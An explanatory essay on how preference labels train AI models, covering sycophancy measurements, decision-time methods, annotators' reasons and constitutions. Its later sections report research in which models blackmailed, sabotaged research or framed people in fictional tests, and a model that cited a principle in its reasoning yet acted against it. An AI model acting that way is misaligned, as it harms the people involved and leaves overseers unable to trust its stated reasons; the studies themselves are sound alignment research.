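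*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in longer conversations. In scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy, their failure rates ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The test also included scenarios in which users deserved some validation. All eight models became worse at giving it when told to prioritise accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate in these scenarios, for example, rose from 0.9% to 25.5%.

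Such figures depend heavily on how researchers define and measure sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that models respond quite differently when a user phrases the same point as a question instead of an assertion. It also cites the concern that researchers usually let an AI judge decide what counts as sycophantic, without checking whether people agree.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of where sycophancy comes from, casts doubt on the idea that annotators simply like flattery. It examined three sets of human preference labels, using an AI judge to rate how strongly each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation. The table shows how often annotators preferred the more validating answer and how often they preferred the less validating one.

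| Dataset | More validating | Equal | Less validating | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment, with annotators from five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

The gaps are small and often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right about a fact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the broad explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But small gaps can have large effects after training. Excluding ties, annotators in Anthropic's dataset chose the more validating answer 59% of the time, almost the same rate as in the worked example above. A reward model trained on cases where agreement was deserved might also learn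 to reward agreement in general.

The datasets differ most when the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, the gap in favour of validation was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, while annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less validating answer. So the bias isn't a fixed feature of human judgment, and developers may be able to reduce it by changing who gives the labels and what annotators are asked to judge.

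Replacing annotators with AI judges would not necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose marking criteria emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with judges whose criteria played these values down. Giving already trained models a profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement more, by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. Better preference labels would therefore not prevent some sycophancy, because it arises after training.

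### Learning the value or the writing style

Labels can also mislead when every annotator chooses well. If the answers that best reflect someone's values also share a style, the labels don't show which of the two the person cares about. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models assume it's the values or the style.

The paper's opening example is a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments. All the doctors happen to be family doctors. An assistant could learn that the patient wants clear explanations, and so recommend a specialist who gives them. Or it could learn only that the patient picks family doctors.

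The benchmark recreates this situation. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 examples in which a user chooses between two AI tools. The user might always choose a tool that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The model then has to predict the user's choice between a tool that avoids harm and uses informal language and one that promotes justice and uses formal language. Its prediction shows whether it followed the value or the style.

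Nine models followed the underlying value 30% of the time on average, below the 50% expected by chance. Giving them 40 examples instead of five made almost no difference. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised the average to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

These figures measure a tendency rather than an error rate, because the value and the style predict the user's past choices equally well and the examples alone don't make either prediction correct. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always reasonable. They checked that people could recognise which option expressed which value, but did not give people the same prediction task, so it is unclear how often a human would follow the value. The models' poor results after the explicit instruction are harder to excuse. The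 models did well when told which value each option expressed, which suggests their main difficulty was working out the value from the examples.

The models in the experiment also learned only from examples in the prompt, without RLHF or any other training on the user's choices. All nine, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now well behind the leading models. Thousands of varied labels would include many cases in which value and style don't occur together, so a reward model trained on them might learn to distinguish the two. But the problem would remain wherever the two always occurred together in the data.

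### The case for relying on behaviour

Many economists would question the need to look for anything behind a choice. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers that began with their purchases instead of the satisfaction they felt, which nobody could observe. If the egg shopper can afford both cartons and buys the cheap one, the purchase reveals a preference for it. As long as a shopper's choices are consistent, an economist can describe the shopper as maximising some quantity, whether or not anything in the shopper's head corresponds to it.

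The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer later defended this approach against colleagues who wanted to use brain scans. They argued that economic models describe only choices, so evidence about the brain can't support or refute them. In their view, if two theories of the mind predict the same choices in every situation, an economist has no reason to prefer either.

When applied to RLHF, the argument is stronger than it may appear, because people's choices can reveal a good deal about how they choose. A researcher could test whether the meadow on the lid misled the egg shopper by offering the same eggs with an accurate label. A developer who suspects that annotators overlook dead links could mark those links and ask the annotators to choose again. People can even express an endorsed judgment by choosing, once they have had the time and information they need. On this view, developers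 can do without a theory of the mind if they collect choices made under better conditions.

RLHF's practical record supports this view. Labelers preferred a small model trained this way to one a hundred times its size, even though the training included no account of how they decided. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) is largely about mismatches between reward models and developers' real goals, but it concludes from the success of products such as ChatGPT that the existing objective is effective enough to justify heavy investment. A reward model may even correct some of its annotators' mistakes. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) found that one reward model disagreed with 26% of the human labels in its training data, and that a separate language model usually disagreed with the annotators in those cases too. The two models may share a bias, but some of the labels were probably mistakes.

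The argument from economics has limits when applied to training AI. Samuelson's theory requires consistent choices, and the students who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other were inconsistent. Gul and Pesendorfer were also defending a way to predict and explain what people do, and they objected to economists acting as therapists who try to improve people's decisions. An economist can fit a formula to the egg shopper's purchases without deciding what the shopper should buy, but a developer who trains an assistant on the same purchases has to decide what it should buy for the shopper, including from shops the shopper has never visited.

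### Serving people who disagree

Even if each annotator chooses sensibly, RLHF fits a single set of scores to people who want different things. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much this costs the average user. They assume that each person values every output somewhere between 0 and 1, and define

distortion = highest achievable average value / average value under the trained model.

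A distortion of 1 is ideal, and a distortion of 2 means that people get half of what they could have had.

For example, suppose a model can present some figures as plain text or as a table. For the 30% of users who rely on a screen reader, the text is worth 1 and the table is worth 0. For everyone else, the text is worth 0.5 and the table 0.8. The text is better on average, at 0.65 against 0.56. But if people choose with a sensitivity (β) of 5, they pick the table in 57% of comparisons, because the labels hardly reflect how much more the choice matters to screen-reader users. A model trained to prefer the table has a distortion of 0.65/0.56, or about 1.16.

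Other groups of users can fare much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person gives only one comparison, every training method has a worst-case distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 2.5 when β is 5 and about 5 when β is 10. The worst case is worse with more consistent annotators, because someone who nearly always picks the option they like slightly better reveals little about how strongly they prefer it.

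Some methods come closer to this limit than others. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model towards a mixture of outputs that no other mixture would beat in a vote. The table compares the worst-case distortion of Nash learning and RLHF when β is large.

| Method | Free to choose any output | Has to stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
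| RLHF | At least about β, and at most a multiple of β² | Grows at least exponentially with β, and has no limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

The exponential growth looked like a serious flaw in RLHF, since developers do keep their models close to the starting point. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, have since traced it to a mismatch between the outputs that annotators compare and the outputs that the starting model tends to produce. They studied RLHF with reward clipping, which limits extreme scores. In a representative case, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to

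β × B,

where B is a limit on the mismatch, measured as the logarithm of how much more or less common an output is in one set than in the other. If there is no mismatch, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by having annotators compare outputs from the model they are about to train, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The result is encouraging for RLHF, but it concerns disagreement between people whose errors are all random, so it doesn't apply when most annotators miss the same dead link. Even a model that serves people well on average can serve some of them badly, such as the screen-reader users.

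### Which tasks suit preference labels

Labels work best when annotators can see everything that matters. With the simulated robot's backflips, for example, nobody needed to research the answer, and people broadly agree about what a backflip is. Much everyday writing is similar. Someone comparing two versions of a thank-you note can read both in full and feel their effect at once. Even most careless annotators will notice when one version is rude or gets the recipient's name wrong.

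Quick consequences help for the same reason. A programmer who runs a suggested command finds out within seconds whether it works and can base the label on the result. Someone who asks for pension advice may not find out for thirty years whether it was good. Until then, the label can reflect only how convincing the advice sounded, so training will favour convincing advice.

Contested values cause a different problem, because people may still disagree when they have more time and better information. Suppose a user asks whether to report a friend's benefit fraud. Annotators may disagree about how to weigh loyalty against honesty, even after a long discussion. Combining their judgments into a single score would hide that disagreement, and the model would give everyone the majority's advice.

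Whether a situation resembles the labelled examples matters most for AI agents. A reward model trained on comparisons of holiday itineraries can probably judge another itinerary well, because developers have many similar labels to check it against. If an agent trained with this model gets access to a traveller's bank account, it can do things that no annotator compared, such as booking a non-refundable flight to secure a low fare. The old labels would show that travellers like low fares, but not whether they want the agent to spend their money without asking.

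## What does decision time add to a choice?

Suppose two annotators both prefer answer A to answer B. One picks it within a second of reading the answers, while the other hesitates for half a minute. Their preference labels are identical, but most people would guess that the first annotator has the stronger preference. In many psychology experiments, people did tend to decide faster when they liked one option much more than the other. A computer can also record decision time without any extra work from the annotator.

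### The drift-diffusion model

Researchers usually interpret decision times with the drift-diffusion model, which describes a two-way choice as a build-up of noisy evidence. Imagine a marker that starts at zero. While a person compares A with B, the marker moves up when something favours A and down when something favours B. The person picks A if the marker reaches a threshold, b, and picks B if it reaches −b first. After t seconds, the marker's position is

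x(t) = vt + W(t).

The drift, v, is the marker's average speed. In the model, it equals the difference between how much the person values A and how much they value B. W(t) is random noise with a variance of t. Because of the noise, the marker will sometimes hit the lower threshold even when the person prefers A, and they will pick B.

A strong preference makes decisions both faster and more consistent. A high threshold makes them slower but more consistent, because a cautious person waits for more evidence. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the model gives these formulas:

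- chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))
- mean choice = tanh(bv)
- mean time = (b/v) × tanh(bv), or b² if v is 0

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a sensitivity of 2b. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, point out that anyone who ignores the times is left with this standard model of choice. The times add a second equation. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time cancels the tanh terms and leaves

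mean choice / mean time = v/b.

The table shows the results for a person with a threshold of 1.

| Drift, v | Chance of choosing A | Mean choice | Mean time (seconds) | Mean choice / mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 |

Decision times are most useful when preferences are strong. Someone with a drift of 4 picks B about once in 3,000 choices, and someone with a drift of 3 about once in 400, so it would take thousands of choices to tell them apart from choices alone. But their mean decision times, 0.25 and 0.33 seconds, differ by a quarter. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product they see. The skips look alike,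 but a customer who hesitates before skipping was probably closer to buying.

Decision times also help distinguish careful annotators with a mild preference from careless ones with a strong preference. Suppose the careful annotators have a drift v of 0.5 and a threshold b of 1, and the careless ones have a drift of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. Both groups pick A equally often, but the careless group takes 0.23 seconds on average, a quarter of the careful group's 0.92. Choices give the product bv and times give the ratio v/b, so together they determine both v and b.

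Inferring the strength of a preference from decision time depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. In a drift-diffusion model, doubling the drift, the threshold and the size of the noise together would change neither the choices nor the decision times, so comparing the strength of two people's preferences requires assuming that their decision processes are equally noisy. Decision times also can't rule out the reversed values that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

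*Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that response times can reveal which option someone prefers without any assumption about how the person's errors are distributed. This works because the spread of the times carries information about the spread of the underlying values. The paper's test correctly recovered every preference from data generated by a drift-diffusion model, even though the test does not use that model.

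### A minority with stronger preferences

Decision times can change which answer seems better for a group. Suppose every annotator has a threshold of 1, and 60% mildly prefer A while 40% strongly prefer B.

| Group | Drift, v | Chance of choosing A | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of annotators | +1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 40% of annotators | −2 | 1.8% | 0.48 |

People choose A in 53.6% of cases, so a standard reward model would give it the higher score. But the average drift is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2, which favours B. The decision times hint at this, because people take 0.53 seconds on average to choose B and 0.76 seconds to choose A.

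Dividing the mean choice by the mean time works for each group of annotators separately, but not when the groups are mixed. The overall mean choice is 0.071 and the overall mean time is 0.650, so the ratio is about +0.11, which still favours A. Averaging everyone's times before dividing removes the information about which group was quick.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found a way to recover the average. They multiply each choice, +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on the decision time t, then average the results. For quick decisions the weight is close to b/t − 1/b, and for slow ones it falls towards zero. With a threshold b of 1, the weights are as follows.

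| Decision time (seconds) | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

Echenique and colleagues prove that, with these weights, the answers of someone with drift v average exactly v. The weighted average over the whole group in the example is therefore −0.2. Each annotator can be anonymous and answer only once, because the method doesn't require information about who belongs to which group.

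The weights depend on the threshold, which developers don't know. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest answers. In a very short time, noise moves the marker much more than drift does, so the rarity of very fast answers depends mainly on how far away the threshold is. For a large number λ,

b ≈ −ln(average of e^(−λt)) / √(2λ).

A large λ makes e^(−λt) tiny for all but the quickest answers. The estimate approaches the true threshold as λ and the number of answers grow, provided λ grows slowly enough. A refined version combines two values of λ to reduce the error.

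If the model holds and everyone has the same threshold, this method will find the option with the highest average value given enough data. It therefore avoids the minimum distortion that Gölz and colleagues proved for methods that use only choices. Those methods have this distortion because votes record only how each person ranks the options. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no voting rule based on such rankings can satisfy a few basic conditions of efficiency and fairness. A method that measures strength of preference is not bound by the theorem, but only because it treats one unit of drift as equally important for everyone. Someone who thinks each person should have one vote could accept every number in the example and still choose A.

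### Methods for ordinary preference data

Calculating a mean choice and a mean time for each pair of answers requires many labels per pair, but most pairs in an RLHF dataset have only one. A developer could train a model to predict the mean time for any pair and use its predictions to train the reward model. However, if the predicted times are 10% too long, the rewards will be about 9% too small.

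Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, reduce this problem by changing the error that training minimises. They start with a rough reward estimate, r₀, which can come from choices alone, and a predicted time, m. For a choice y (+1 or −1) that took time t, the error for a new estimate r of the reward difference is

(y − (t − m)r₀ − rm)².

The middle term corrects for mistakes in the predicted time. If m is too long, t − m tends to be negative, so subtracting it raises an estimate that would otherwise be too small. The remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the predicted time and the rough reward estimate, so the result can be accurate even when neither of them is. For example, if the predicted time is 10% too long and the rough reward estimate is 20% too large, the corrected reward is less than 2% too large.

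*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses decision times without modelling them in detail. It assumes only that, when the same annotator makes similar comparisons, a faster choice usually means a stronger preference. If an annotator takes 4 seconds over one pair of answers and 9 over a similar pair, training encourages a larger score gap for the first pair but doesn't specify how much larger. A different annotator's 6-second choice isn't ranked against these two. Training still encourages the chosen answer in each pair to score higher. A comparison with no recorded time can form a group of its own, which the method treats exactly as ordinary Bradley–Terry training does.

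### Tests with simulated and real times

Most of the favourable evidence comes from simulated decision times. Li, Zhang and colleagues studied a bandit problem, in which a program has a limited amount of a person's time and must choose which questions to ask before naming the person's favourite option. They took three datasets of real choices and response times, including one in which 31 people compared snacks, and fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person. They then used the fitted models to simulate the answers and decision times the program received. Adding decision times consistently reduced wrong recommendations. But the simulated people all followed the drift-diffusion model, so the test couldn't show how well the method works when real people depart from it.

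Sawarni and colleagues simulated choices and decision times for 500,000 examples from Pick-a-Pic, a real dataset of AI-generated images, treating an existing reward model's scores as the truth. Their method recovered those scores more accurately than training on choices alone. Kaufmann and colleagues also began with artificial data, giving each simulated annotator a different speed. Their method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% as much data.

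Tests with real decision times are rarer. Echenique and colleagues reanalysed 13,793 decisions in which 98 people chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one up to a year later. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and averaged the results, then tried to recover that average from a pool of anonymous answers.

In another test, Sun, Xu and Wei trained the small language model GPT-2 to predict people's choices from a few examples of their earlier ones (*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, 2026). The 42 people in their data had chosen between gambles that would win them one of two foods.

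In the third test, Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI answers, with four judging each pair. One version used real response times, compared only with other times from the same annotator. A second used annotators' own reports of whether their preference was slight or clear. A third used no response times and treated agreement among the four annotators as a sign of a strong preference.

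| Test | Signal added to the choices | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echenique and colleagues, money now or later | Real times | Similarity to the target levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Sun and colleagues, food gambles, new people with 16 examples each | Real times | 63.1% of choices predicted | 70.5% |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, AI answers | Real times | Ordinary reward model | Poor performance; times were not a useful signal |
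| Kaufmann and colleagues, AI answers | Stated strength | Ordinary reward model | 0.6 points higher on the test RewardBench 2, not statistically significant |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, AI answers | Agreement among annotators | Ordinary reward model | 3.0 points higher on RewardBench 2 |

The money result is a small improvement on an estimate that was already close. Its target also came from choices alone, so the test shows that decision times can partly replace knowing who gave each answer, but not that they measure strength of preference correctly. The food gain was larger but depended on having enough examples. With four examples per person instead of 16, adding decision times raised accuracy only from 58.1% to 60.5%. In a separate test with simulated people, adding them helped GPT-2 with unfamiliar kinds of people but lowered its accuracy on familiar ones from 92.5% to 90.5%.

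The only one of these tests that used real times from people comparing AI answers therefore failed. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the annotation task was the cause, because the crowdworkers also had to rate the strength of each preference, judge several categories and write justifications. The recorded time may have included all of this. A simpler task might give better results, but they have not tested that.

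The success with agreement doesn't support using decision times, because agreement measures something else. It also costs more to collect, since each pair needs several labels. In the example with the 60% and 40% groups, the annotators split almost evenly, so a method based on agreement would give A a small lead and miss the minority's stronger preference for B, which decision times are supposed to reveal.

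### What else makes an answer slow

The drift-diffusion model describes the time someone spends deciding, but a recorded response time also includes the time they need to take in the options, which psychologists call non-decision time. In the food gambles, Li, Zhang and colleagues estimated it at about 0.75 seconds on average, and ignoring it made little difference to their results. People can take in pictures of food at a glance, but reading two pages of legal advice takes much longer.

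Suppose an annotator with a threshold of 1 strongly prefers one of two long answers (v = 2) and mildly prefers one of two short answers (v = 0.5). Reading the long pair takes 20 seconds and reading the short pair takes 5. If a developer uses the total time, including reading, the ratio of mean choice to mean time is 0.047 for the long pair and 0.078 for the short pair, so the mild preference looks stronger.

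Echenique and colleagues show how a developer could estimate and subtract reading time if it were the same for every pair. When text length varies, they suggest adding length to the features that determine the drift. This fix is awkward because changing the drift makes one answer look better, whereas a long text can slow down an annotator whichever answer they prefer. Reading and deciding also overlap, since an annotator who spots a dangerous error in the first paragraph may decide before reaching the second.

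People also differ in caution. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimated thresholds from 0.715 to 2.467 for the 42 people in the food experiment. Two annotators could value A over B equally, each with a drift of 1, but have different thresholds.

| Threshold, b | Chance of choosing A | Mean time (seconds) | Strength inferred from choices alone, bv | Strength inferred from choices and times, v/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
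| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 | 2 | 0.5 |

If a developer assumes that both annotators have a threshold of 1, the cautious annotator's preference looks twice as strong as it is when estimated from choices alone, and half as strong as it is when decision times are added. Adding times therefore reverses the error caused by differences in caution instead of removing it.

A developer could estimate each annotator's threshold separately with enough answers from each person, but not with one anonymous answer per person. Echenique and colleagues call differences in thresholds "not harmless" and prove that their estimate then approaches the lowest threshold in the group, so cautious people can lose nearly all their influence. A two-second answer from someone with a threshold of 2 should get a weight of 0.50, but if the estimated threshold is 1, it gets 0.004. They suggest estimating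 a separate threshold for each type of task, interface or group of annotators, which works only if the thresholds within each category are similar.

Comparing times only within one annotator, as Kaufmann and colleagues do, is a good way to handle differences in speed between people. Developers can narrow the comparison further, to texts of similar length or to a single work session, since the annotator may get tired. But a method that never compares one person's times with another's can't use some of the evidence that made times attractive. In the mixed group, the evidence that B was better on average came from comparing the quick people who chose B with the slower people who chose A. Comparisons within one annotator can show which of that person's preferences are strongest, but not whether they care more than someone else does.

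Annotators who click without reading are a further problem, because they answer very fast and fast answers get large weights. If their clicks are random, they cancel out over many answers but still add a lot of noise. If they usually click the option on the left, their clicks don't cancel out unless the developer randomises the order of the options. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers' attention varies and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable answers.

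Few preference datasets for language models record response times, although MultiPref does. A more useful record than a bare timestamp would note when both answers appeared, when the annotator finished scrolling and when they clicked. These times would be easy to add, but collecting them would mean monitoring workers more closely. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn of risks to privacy and of bias against people who respond slowly. For example, an annotator who reads in a second language could have less influence on the trained model even if they cared just as much about the answers.

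### Strong preferences and endorsed ones

Even a perfect measurement of drift would show only how strongly someone favoured an option while choosing. The owner of the smart pantry might grab the Doritos in half a second, and a pantry that learned from decision times would infer a strong desire for them. In a sense the owner does want them, but would endorse the opposite choice. A fast choice can also rest on a false belief. If the picture of a meadow immediately convinces the egg shopper, the shopper will reach for the cheap carton without hesitating.

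A slow choice is also ambiguous. An annotator may hesitate between two greetings because neither matters. They may hesitate just as long over whether an assistant should advise someone to report a friend's fraud, because loyalty and honesty both matter a lot to them. The drift is close to zero in both cases, since it measures the difference between the options and not the importance of the decision. A reward model trained on these times would learn that the annotator barely minds which advice the assistant gives. Asking the annotator what made the choice difficult would quickly show that they do care.

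## Can people's stated reasons supply what labels leave out?

The simplest way to find out why an annotator preferred an answer is to ask. Annotators can write a sentence beside each label, criticise the answer they rejected, think aloud while they compare answers, or talk to an interviewer. Each method produces the annotator's own description of their decision.

AI researchers usually use "process supervision" differently, to mean having people judge each step of an AI's work. Their judgments show whether the AI's steps are sound, but very little about how the people made those judgments.

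### Marking an AI's working

Suppose a shopper buys three cartons of a dozen eggs at $3 each and has a voucher for $2 off the total. The bill is 3 × $3 − $2 = $7. An AI might reach the right answer like this:

| Step in the AI's answer | Annotator's mark |
|---|---|
| A carton of 12 eggs costs $3, so each dollar buys 12 ÷ 3 = 4 eggs. | Correct |
| There are 3 cartons, so the bill is 4 + 3 = $7. | Wrong |

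Someone who checked only the final answer would approve this solution and miss the error that marking the steps would catch. But the marks would be the same whether the annotator redid the sum, noticed that eggs plus cartons can't make dollars, or followed an answer key. They also wouldn't show whether the annotator cared about hens.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared marking the steps of a solution with rewarding correct final answers. The two methods produced about the same number of correct answers, but sound reasoning required step marks or a reward model that imitated them. Their best system cut the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% for the previous best.

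Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human marks on individual solution steps for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They used reward models to pick one answer from many attempts at each competition math problem. A reward model trained on the step marks picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for one trained on whether final answers were correct. Other researchers soon replaced the human marks with automatic estimates of how often each step led to the right answer. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mainly on whether final answers were correct, and reported that the benefits of step-by-step reward models didn't justify the extra computation.

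Annotators' marks on the steps of an AI's reasoning reveal more about the annotators when the steps contain value judgments. If an AI argues that loyalty to a friend never matters when the friend has committed benefit fraud, an annotator who marks that step wrong shows something about how they weigh loyalty. But they may have reached their own view through different reasoning from the AI's.

### Reasons written beside labels

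*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a label that is easy to misread. A user tells an AI, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one answer, the AI says it doesn't speak that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, it says it doesn't know the words "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for more context. The annotator chose the second answer.

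The annotator wrote that the first answer seemed a little snarky and dismissive, while the second was more open to a playful exchange. The second answer is also longer and more precise, so from the label alone a developer might conclude that the annotator likes detail, and a model might wrongly learn to write longer answers.

Bell and colleagues used notes like this to write principles for an AI. A language model turned each note into general principles. The researchers then grouped similar ones, had the model summarise each group, and kept the principles that best predicted annotators' choices. They added principles drawn from people's general statements about how AI should behave. For comparison, they made another list by having a language model guess the reasons behind the labels.

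Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 personally preferred the one based on reasons and general statements. But half of its ten principles came from the general statements, so the survey doesn't show how much the annotators' reasons helped. When another 50 people rated principles individually, they had no significant preference between the two sources overall.

The researchers also trained a small model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model trained on the new list made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other model. Again, the general statements may explain much of the difference, because annotators rarely mention safety when they explain a choice.

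| Theme | Share of annotators' reasons that mention it | Share of general statements that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

These figures are rough because they come from keyword counts on two different groups of people, but the pattern makes sense. Asking people to explain a choice can clarify what mattered in it, but it won't reveal a value that the choice never involved. For example, someone comparing two harmless explanations of photosynthesis has no reason to mention discrimination.

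Reasons are also harder to collect than choices. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* that asking only for choices keeps the task simple and lets researchers gather millions of judgments.

### Rubrics and constitutions

A developer can apply one person's reason to many answers by turning it into a line in a rubric. The note about the flurk might become "Asks about unfamiliar words without belittling the user", worth two points. An AI judge could then use that line to score thousands of answers that no annotator has seen.

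A constitution contains broader principles, which are harder to apply. *C3AI* (2025) found that models trained on an early Anthropic constitution did better with specific prohibitions, such as avoiding harmful content, than with abstract principles, such as benefiting humanity. On the abstract principles, a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's less than 35% of the time. Yet these principles matched human preferences better than the prohibitions did.

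In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains them. The company says a model has to understand why its developers want certain behaviour if it is to use good judgment in unfamiliar situations. Its Claude models use the document to produce training material, including conversations, answers that fit the document's values, and rankings of possible answers.

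*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how a rule given without reasons might backfire. For example, a model might learn always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this doesn't serve the person. It might then conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person, and act that way in other situations. The document still keeps some firm rules, mainly where mistakes would have severe consequences or where people might try to argue the model out of good behaviour.

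Anthropic's constitution explains its guidance with the company's own reasons, not reasons collected from annotators. These explanations may help a model understand what Anthropic wants without showing it what the public wants.

### Do explanations improve behaviour in new situations?

The most direct evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026). They tested models at Anthropic in fictional scenarios where an AI could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured the size of each set in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

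| Further training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 15% |
| About the same amount, with the AI also discussing its values and ethics | About 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of an AI advising users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% suggests that reasons taught the model something that good behaviour alone did not. But the researchers produced the better examples by giving the AI extra instructions, such as "be honest" and "respect human decisions", and those instructions may have improved the answers in other ways too. The AI also wrote the reasons itself, so the result doesn't show that annotators' notes would work as well.

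The advice data are impressive because they differ so much from the test, in which the AI itself faced the dilemma and could act. In the training data, a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, traces much of the original problem to gaps in RLHF. Nearly all the alignment training for the Claude 4 models used ordinary conversations, in which the AI had no tools. That had been enough for chatbots, but it didn't prepare the models to act on their own.

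Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less successful attempt. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, including their reasons for rejecting the alternative, and another on documents about AIs that behaved badly. After further training in reasoning, the two models performed about equally well on most conversation tests and, on average, on tests where they acted as agents.

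Differences between the experiments might explain this. OpenAI used stories about particular scenarios instead of a constitution, and deliberately left out later safety training. Its result shows that describing good conduct isn't always enough, but documents could still help when combined with good examples.

### When examples contradict the explanation

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how documents and examples interact. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading voyages to crews. The AI can either follow a charter for sharing work fairly among qualified crews or choose the cheapest crew.

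The researchers trained each model on documents describing one of these approaches, then gave it 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. In tests where the approaches conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, while the one that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This suggests that written explanations can determine which approach a model learns when the examples fit both.

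This effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 2% of the examples (164) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. If the same happens with preference labels, a few consistent mistakes could outweigh a long explanation of what the developer wants.

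Another test left two of the charter's seven rules out of the examples. Models that had read documents about all seven followed the two omitted rules more often than models that had read unrelated documents, but not reliably. The rate rose from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them.

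A further experiment trained the model with reinforcement learning instead of examples to copy. The model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Keswani and colleagues raise the more general problem that developers can't reliably check whether a principle a model cites influenced its decision. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes one response, which is to train models to make their explanations and behaviour agree. Agreement improved even on principles left out of the training, though a model can also be consistent in citing and following a bad principle.

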